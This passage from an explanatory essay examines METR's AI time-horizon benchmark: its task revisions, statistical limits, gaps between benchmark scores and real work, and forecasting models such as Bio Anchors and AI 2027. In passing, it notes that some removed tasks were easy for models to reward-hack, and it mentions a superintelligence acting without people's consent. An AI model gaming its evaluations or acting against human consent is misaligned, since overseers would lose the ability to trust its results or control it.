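A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each take one and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes the next problem.

The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to an experienced employee, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day of an established engineer's job. The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work in the task suite. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

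Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than any exponential.

### The January 2026 revision

METR's first major revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the estimates changed most for models from the start and end of the period since 2023.

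| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Nearly all the new figures were within the old uncertainty intervals, but they were lower for the old models and higher for the recent ones. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It had no strict rule for which tasks belong in the suite, and it says the revision showed how much it needs one.

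METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, and checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks in both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Some of that is chance variation between runs, but METR found that o3 and GPT-4o did slightly but consistently better in the old system. These differences are small next to the published intervals, though a newspaper might report a gap of this size between two companies' models as meaningful.

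Adding more long tasks made the figures for strong models more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, compared with 6 of the original 14, and used estimated times for the rest. The published intervals are calculated as if every human time were exact, so they don't account for possible errors in those 26 estimates.

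### Running out of long tasks

METR needs many tasks near the length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, including some the model fails, to estimate that length. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and that models would soon be too capable for those tasks to measure.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or nearly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and was already revising that guess upward by March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) still does not take the 12-hour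 figure literally and calls the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning that it has too few tasks left that strong models fail.

The raw results are easier to interpret. Cotra's post counts 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That is good evidence that the model was much stronger than its predecessors, but 19 tasks are too few to measure how much stronger. On the example curve above, doubling task length from two hours to four lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points, and three tasks are 16% of 19. So if the estimate depended on those 19 tasks alone, different results on three of them would change the horizon by roughly a factor of two.

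In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview, the April model with the 17.4-hour horizon, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Raising that limit requires longer tasks. METR's rule for fitting the trend, which Malo and colleagues followed in their projection, leaves out models above the limit. This is reasonable because a few very noisy points could swing the line, but it removes only high values, so over time it would make the fitted trend look slower than it is.

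METR updated its task suite in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the update, which covers newer models and focuses on the abilities that matter for AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, says the new suite includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old one. It also has more open-ended tasks and tests of judgement, on which models did less well. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site *The Information*, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

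Those two figures roughly agree. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times the 320-minute time horizon that METR gave Opus 4.5, or 2.9 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes ten and a half months, from November 2025 to October 2026. The match is only rough because the starting and ending time horizons come from different sets of tasks.

The new doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is slightly shorter than the four months in the January 2026 fit to models released since 2023, and longer than the 89 days METR got that month for models released since 2024. Reading it as a sudden acceleration would therefore be a mistake, though an easy one to make. Newsroom America and Faisal both compare it with an original chart that they say showed a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 paper gave about seven. The new figure shows that horizons were still growing quickly after the old suite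 had stopped giving usable numbers. It is weaker evidence about the slowdown that some analysts had expected from mid-2026, because a few slow months would barely change an average over two or three years of models.

The difficulty that caused the old suite to run out remains with the new tasks. METR has to pay for a week of expert work to time one person on a week-long task, and about half of the earlier attempts at much shorter tasks failed. Kwa and colleagues warned that a suite of very long tasks might be impractical to build, partly because realistic long tasks often need a person to grade them. As horizons grow, more of the scale is likely to depend on task lengths that are estimated rather than measured.

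### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI depends on how they measured difficulty. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated difficulty from the AI systems' results, using item-response theory, a method developed for school tests. If strong AI systems pass a task and weak ones fail it, the task is hard, however long it took a person. Nguyen and Fithian then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

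A flexible curve will always fit the data it was fitted to at least as well as METR's straight line, so it was tested on tasks it hadn't seen. The 79 task families were divided into five groups, and the curve was fitted to four groups and used to predict results on the fifth, with each group left out in turn. The flexible curve predicted better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures used, which included several versions of the Brier score. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For some of these, the flexible curve's horizon estimate fell outside METR's original interval. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

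Task difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability was enough to move a model's horizon across most of that range. A literal reading of horizons would therefore show a sudden jump in the GPT-4 era without a corresponding jump in ability. METR's straight-line method smooths over this flat range, which helps explain why its points come so close to Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability. The chart's steady rise therefore tracks growth in ability better than growth in task length.

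Their method doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume the exponential growth, which they don't dispute. They also confirm that, across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how difficult it is for AI. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem of unequal steps applies to every existing measure of AI. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has a unit of AI capability with that property, so phrases like "improving exponentially" describe the measure and not necessarily the capability it is meant to track.

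That objection is strongest against claims about how much better AI has become. A forecaster who only wants to know when models will complete month-long software tasks doesn't need equal units, but does need the pace to continue. If past doublings were easier than they looked, they are a poor guide to how long the next ones will take.

### Training on similar tasks

AI companies train their models heavily on programming problems that a computer can check, and METR's suite consists mostly of such problems. The trend might therefore reflect companies' effort on this type of task and rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this. It found a recent speed-up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and where answers are easy to verify. It found no speed-up on a fourth measure,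 WeirdML V2, which used a setup that recent training had not focused on. However, Epoch AI notes that it had only about a year of earlier data for WeirdML V2, too little to detect a change reliably.

METR's precautions mainly address a narrower worry, that models have seen the answers. It keeps some tasks private and uses only providers that agree not to store them. Kwa and colleagues also tested three models on five issues from METR's internal code, which could not have been in any training data. The models did about as well as their horizons implied, provided that each issue's length was measured by the time a contractor needed rather than the much shorter time a maintainer needed. This is useful evidence against simple memorisation, but it comes from only five issues and from 2024 models, which predate a large expansion of this kind of training by companies.

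Kwa and colleagues at METR acknowledge that training models to carry out long sequences of actions could explain the faster growth since 2024. They thought such training was more likely to speed up the trend than to slow it, but said it might have been a one-off gain from easy improvements. They add that if results on their tasks turn out not to generalise, forecasters will need more realistic benchmarks. These concerns weaken the case for using the trend as a stand-in for AI progress as a whole, but they don't make the measured horizons wrong, since a model that has practised on similar problems really can solve them.

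### The slope and the level

Kwa and colleagues wrote in the original paper that they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to choose easy tasks, every model's horizon would be too long, and the trend line would be higher but no steeper. Likewise, if all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

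METR treats the human time for each task as known, although it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or 1.2 doublings. Random uncertainty in the human times had a smaller effect, widening the intervals by 14%.

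Errors that differ between short and long tasks can bias the slope. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which can't be checked with METR's public data. If so, the times for hard tasks are too short relative to those for easy ones, and the true trend is steeper than the fitted one.

Kwa and colleagues found an error of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects. Annotators estimated how long each problem would take a human, and for the easiest problems their estimates were much shorter than the times METR's contractors needed. Weak models therefore got horizons that were too short, which made later progress look faster. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024.

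METR's long tasks could cause a similar error, because most of their times are also estimates. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon on the revised suite rose from 3.5 minutes to 320. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every five months. If overestimates of the long tasks had doubled the Opus 4.5 figure, the correct count would be 5.5 doublings, or one about every six months. A fit through many models would usually change less than this two-model comparison, but the effect grows when the fit covers a shorter period.

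The slope of the trend is therefore more reliable than its level, as long as the tasks and the starting year stay the same. Changing either has moved the slope more than any of ErnestScribbler's corrections to the human times. Revising the task suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and METR's January fits give doubling times from 89 to 196 days, depending on the starting year. The data are much better evidence that horizons on software tasks have been doubling every three to seven months than that a particular model has a 17-hour horizon.

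## Whether benchmark trends carry over to real work

METR's time horizons come from software tasks that a program can score. Anyone who uses them to forecast effects on jobs or AI research has to assume that success on such tasks carries over to much messier work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people post the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, which the benchmark's design can't support.

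### What the test tasks leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well. Lee expects these complications to matter more as AI takes on tasks that last weeks or months. Employers also struggle to judge such work when humans do it, which is partly why nobody has a good test of it.

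For its original paper, METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is hard to undo, and found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. However, success rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner halves, which suggests that messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement much. Even the messiest of these tasks were less messy than most jobs.

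METR's follow-up work changed the scoring instead of the tasks. It compared automated tests, which check whether code runs correctly, with a holistic review of whether the project could use the code. On 18 tasks from open-source projects, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the automated tests about 38% of the time. Reviewers found none of its code ready to use, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality. The sample was small and the model is now old, but a pass on METR's main suite doesn't mean a colleague would accept the work.

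Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the horizons for software and screen-based work both double every 131 days, screen-based work is about two years behind.

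The time a task takes humans doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed at it either. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs with their real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate, and the METR note doesn't explain why.

According to the same note, benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. A benchmark made of such tasks could show faster progress than models are making across work in general.

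### Tests of judgement

For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that no program can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged whether the evaluations would be useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations clearly useful, though according to Newsroom America newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were around the borderline. A year earlier, models had been clearly below it. That is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

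Judgement may improve more slowly than coding because reinforcement learning is harder to apply when a computer can't check the answer. A choice of research direction, for example, may take months to prove right or wrong. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

### Naam's comparison with company records

AI companies also have evidence of how well their agents do work that their own researchers need done. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses this evidence to argue that benchmark-based forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. Naam, a futurist known for early forecasts of the boom in solar power and batteries, had already argued against the idea of runaway AI progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

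His comparison divides a projected time horizon by one observed inside a company. Many recent models have no METR horizon, so the projection starts from their scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index and converts them to hours, based on how the two measures relate in models that have both. All the ratios below are for 80% success.

| Projection | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
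|---|---|---|
| Index score of the same model, converted to hours | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Highest index score on 1 September 2026, converted to hours | 133 | 177 |

Dividing the last row's projection of 26.7 hours by the two ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam takes Google's figure from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates to 13 October 2026.

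OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September edition of a report on its researchers' use of agents, grouped the agents' tasks by how long they would take a human. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

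OpenAI announced in the same report that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, because completing some long tasks with help is much easier than completing four out of five alone.

The November edition, OpenAI's *The jagged frontier* (2026), updated the figures to October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates without human intervention shown in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from a rough calculation that fits METR's type of curve to those rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

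| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to determine a curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data. Still, 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. OpenAI also accepts that there is a gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI found that models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

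Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

### How much of the gap is real

Naam responds to three objections: the index may be a poor way to estimate horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible.

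The working-week horizon reported for models such as GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check on the index. If that horizon is for 50% success, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, the 80% horizon should be about 7 to 10 hours. Naam's same-model projection for OpenAI is fairly close, at about six and a half hours (33 times 12 minutes), assuming the internal horizon is the same in both of his comparisons. But his figure of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high, while 33 and 41 look reasonable.

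A large lead for Anthropic wouldn't change those two lower ratios, because each compares a company's model with the same company's records. It would matter for a forecast about the whole industry, though. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. It gave METR access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

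Impossible tasks could distort the result badly. A researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or find an effect that doesn't exist. In the earlier example, a model had a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes. Suppose some share of tasks of every length is impossible.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
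| 10% | 93 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 15% | 79 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 19% | 69 minutes | 45 seconds |
| 20% or more | 67 minutes or less | None |

If 19% of tasks were impossible, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon about thirtyfold, enough to explain nearly all of Naam's gap for OpenAI. The 50% horizon would fall by less than half, so it is safer to compare. Naam's same-model projection implies a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 40 hours, 12 to 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures, and impossible tasks can't explain most of that difference.

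Differences in familiarity with the work could account for much or even all of the gap at 50% success. METR measures how long tasks take newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the project. On METR's internal code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. At that ratio, a 15-minute task for an OpenAI researcher could count as 75 minutes to four and a half hours on METR's scale.

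In that case the METR horizon would be accurate for newcomers but would still mislead a forecaster who wants to know when AI will replace OpenAI's researchers, who aren't newcomers. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which at 131 days each would push back any date on METR's trend line by 22 months.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would be worse for the forecasts because the doubling time itself would be wrong. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. By the rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, the 80% horizon has also grown slowly since March, by only about a quarter. But the 50% horizon more than doubled, at a rate of one doubling every five months, which is only a little slower than METR's trend since 2023. The evidence for a widening gap therefore depends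 heavily on requiring 80% reliability.

A growing share of impossible tasks could cause this pattern, but a constant share wouldn't, because it would shorten every month's horizon by the same factor. OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time, which might have brought in more tasks that no agent could complete. But The Rundown AI notes that researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which would make the agents' improvement look larger than it was.

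### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Freelance work provides a check that doesn't depend on AI companies' internal records. For *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

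These scores support both sides of the argument. The 2.5% score came when leading models already had horizons of hours on METR's tasks, so success on those tasks was a poor guide to whether a client would accept a finished project. Thirteen months later the best score was more than 16 times higher, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is slow wherever people judge the whole result. However, a freelance project starts with a brief and ends with a delivery, so it tests the quality of finished work better than it tests the knowledge an employee builds up about colleagues, code and past decisions.

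AI's effect on the economy is much smaller. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from investment and rising wealth, not from AI doing useful work. Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

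A small effect on GDP is weak evidence about capability, though, because it could mean either that AI still fails at most valuable work or that businesses have been slow to use AI that already works.

### Capability and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Sarma and colleagues, they treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages. Organisations have to retrain people, rearrange work and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and in fields such as medicine they must also show that a system is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. If they are right, METR's trend could continue unchanged without bringing that transformation much closer.

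OpenAI has reported two small examples of this. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) notes that daily life changed little after AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a human in conversation. According to *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's own staff kept using ChatGPT as their default AI tool for months after the company released Codex, its coding agent.

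But that delay was short. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and by October the figure for agents was $2,400. An AI company has the expertise, access and a strong incentive to adopt its own tools, and it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt them.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) sets out the main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from people who expect rapid change. They argue that AI will first automate most of the work of building better AI, that the improved systems will speed up that work further, and that the resulting superintelligence will transform the world far faster than electricity or the internet did. The early steps could happen inside a few companies while most businesses are still learning to use the previous year's chatbots.

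According to this reply, AI doesn't need to be widely adopted, but it still has to do difficult work. In OpenAI's internal records of AI research, which has to be automated first, agents failed more than half of unaided tasks longer than two hours. METR's evaluation-design task tests another part of the same job, and models were only borderline useful on it.

Automating research might not lead to runaway progress either. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation sooner than he used to, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit progress after that. Even a superintelligence would need people's permission to run factories, treat patients or change laws, unless it could act without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore still applies to the last step, where AI changes the world outside the companies that develop it.

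### Which milestones the trend can inform

METR's trend is most useful for forecasting the Automated Coder, AI that can replace a company's software engineers. METR's tasks are the kind this AI would have to do, and companies' records can help correct for the difference between newcomers and employees. Researchers could still steer the agents, so this milestone may not require 80% success without help, and Naam's 12-minute horizon may be too strict a standard for it.

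A Superhuman AI Researcher has to choose good questions and recognise bad results as well as write code. Time horizons on software tasks can help forecasters estimate when AI will be able to do the programming, but not when it will be able to do the rest. METR's tests of judgement are closer to what a forecaster needs, though their results don't yet form a trend.

AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks only once it reaches their level in its weakest important field. Time horizons on software tasks are a poor guide to when that will happen, because horizons for using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter and many fields have no measurements. High-level machine intelligence also includes physical work, and METR's note on the limits of time horizons put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

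Full automation of labour, as the surveys define it, requires machines that could do every job more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them. Slow adoption therefore doesn't delay it directly, but the difficulty of automating physical work and the cost of the machines do. Transformative AI, by contrast, requires society to change. A benchmark trend can help estimate when the necessary abilities might exist, but the date of that change also depends on how quickly people and institutions use those abilities.

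## Forecasting models that combine trends with judgement

A trend line extended at a constant pace leaves out any slowdown in the growth of computing power and any help that AI gives to its own development. Some forecasters build models that include these factors, using their own estimates for quantities nobody has measured.

### From uncertain inputs to a distribution

In such a model, each uncertain input gets a range of plausible values instead of a single number. In a method called Monte Carlo simulation, a computer randomly picks one value for each input, works out the date those values imply, and repeats this thousands of times. If a tenth of the runs reach the milestone by 2027 and half reach it by 2031, the forecast gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a median of 2031.

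One input can account for most of the uncertainty in a forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI needs another 8 to 12 doublings to reach a milestone, and that each will take between 3 and 12 months. If each doubling takes six months, the milestone is four to six years away, depending on how many doublings are needed. If ten doublings are needed, it is two and a half to ten years away, depending on the doubling time. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the range chosen for the doubling time, and if that range is a guess, so is most of the forecast. Running more simulations produces a smoother curve but adds no information about the doubling time.

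### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, presented the most influential early model of this kind in *Draft report on AI timelines* (September 2020). She wanted to know when a developer could afford enough computing power to train a transformative model. She had no good capability trend to extend, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it.

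There is no single answer to how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra used six comparisons, or anchors, and kept some weight for the possibility that all of them were too low. Epoch AI gives the central estimates in arithmetic operations, assuming 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short feedback | 10³² | 15% |
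| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized neural network, long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

"Feedback" here means how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The short version ranges from one second to about 17 minutes, the medium version from there to about 12 days, and the long version from there to about 32 years. Cotra considered the amount of experience needed the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

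Cotra then estimated when someone could pay for that much computation. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years before levelling off. She also assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

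Most forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than that. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but newer estimates put the figure at about 200%, a threefold improvement. Her main source was a study of how little computing power newer programs needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system. Progress on this easy, already solved task was much slower than progress at the frontier. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

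Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the central anchors were about a trillion times higher. Closing that gap takes nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. The growth rate mattered more than the strange-looking anchors, which were the critics' main target. Making the anchor a thousand times too high or too low would shift the date by only about five years at the slower rate.

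Cotra's model used fixed values for several growth assumptions. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn pointed out that this made the model overconfident, since a range for algorithmic progress would have produced more early arrival dates.

Tom Davidson published an extended version in 2023 that allowed AI to speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox later put newer growth figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. That matches many current forecasts, but the agreement doesn't show that 2030 is right, and AGI has not yet arrived, so the forecast can't be confirmed.

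A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less charitable explanation for the original date, that social pressure had already fixed a respectable answer and Cotra would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. Alexander replied that she had hardly any other research on algorithmic progress to choose from, and that even the study's own figure would have given a date that was much too late. The commenter answered that Cotra later shortened her timelines by changing about five other things, so the model did leave room to adjust. Neither argument settles what happened, but this kind of bias is hard to rule out in a model with many inputs set by judgement.

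### The AI 2027 timelines model

By 2025, forecasters could start from the capability trend in METR's time horizons. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, uses that trend in a model that forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a higher bar than the Automated Coder. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

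The AI 2027 timelines forecast uses two methods to predict when a superhuman coder will arrive. The simpler one extrapolates the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. It starts from the 15 minutes METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses a central doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half. Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He would have said six months if the horizon were measured on real work and timed against the best people. He raised the estimate to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its human testers are slower than top engineers.

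The second method, which Lifland preferred, starts when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses. It then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland's central estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 7 for becoming cheap and fast enough, and 5.5 for unknown obstacles, plus about 3 for two smaller gaps. All but the first are mostly guesses about future systems. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for working without feedback, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch allowed 18.

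Both methods assume that AI gradually speeds up AI research. The final column includes the forecasters' adjustments for anything outside the models.

| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Time horizons | Benchmark and gaps | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | – | 2032 | 2033 |

The middle column compares people using the same model. Their inputs alone moved its median by five years.

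### When each doubling is faster than the last

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without help from AI researchers. In those runs, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

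As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings take no more than 10T, or ten times the first doubling time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon passes every threshold within 45 months, or by January 2029 if the count starts in April 2025.

| Threshold, starting from 15 minutes | Doublings needed | Constant 4.5-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
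|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years of work | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |
| 1 million years of work | 32.9 | 148 months | 44 months |

On the faster curve, Jurkovic's six weeks and Lifland's ten years give results only eight months apart. The fraction by which each doubling shortens matters much more. The limit is T divided by that fraction, so 5% would give 90 months and 20% would give 22.5. Yet the April 2025 model fixed the fraction at 10% in every run.

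The table below leaves out the assumed help from AI researchers. The first column is a rough calculation from Lifland's central inputs that allows about three months for cost, speed and the lead of unreleased models. The second column gives the model's own dates with the same inputs.

| Date for a superhuman coder | No speed-up from AI | With speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doublings | August 2031 | September 2028 |
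| Each doubling 10% shorter | July 2028 | January 2027 |

Extending the trend in METR's data to Lifland's threshold gives 2031. The forecasters' two assumptions about faster progress bring that date forward to the start of 2027.

There were reasons for the faster curve. METR's recent data showed shorter doubling times. Going from one-month to two-month tasks also seems a smaller step for a person than going from one day to two, because long projects all draw on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. And an exponential would never reach the infinite horizon that Kwa and colleagues expected of an AI able to do every human task. But none of these reasons implies 10% in particular, or a curve that becomes infinite within four years.

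### titotal's critique

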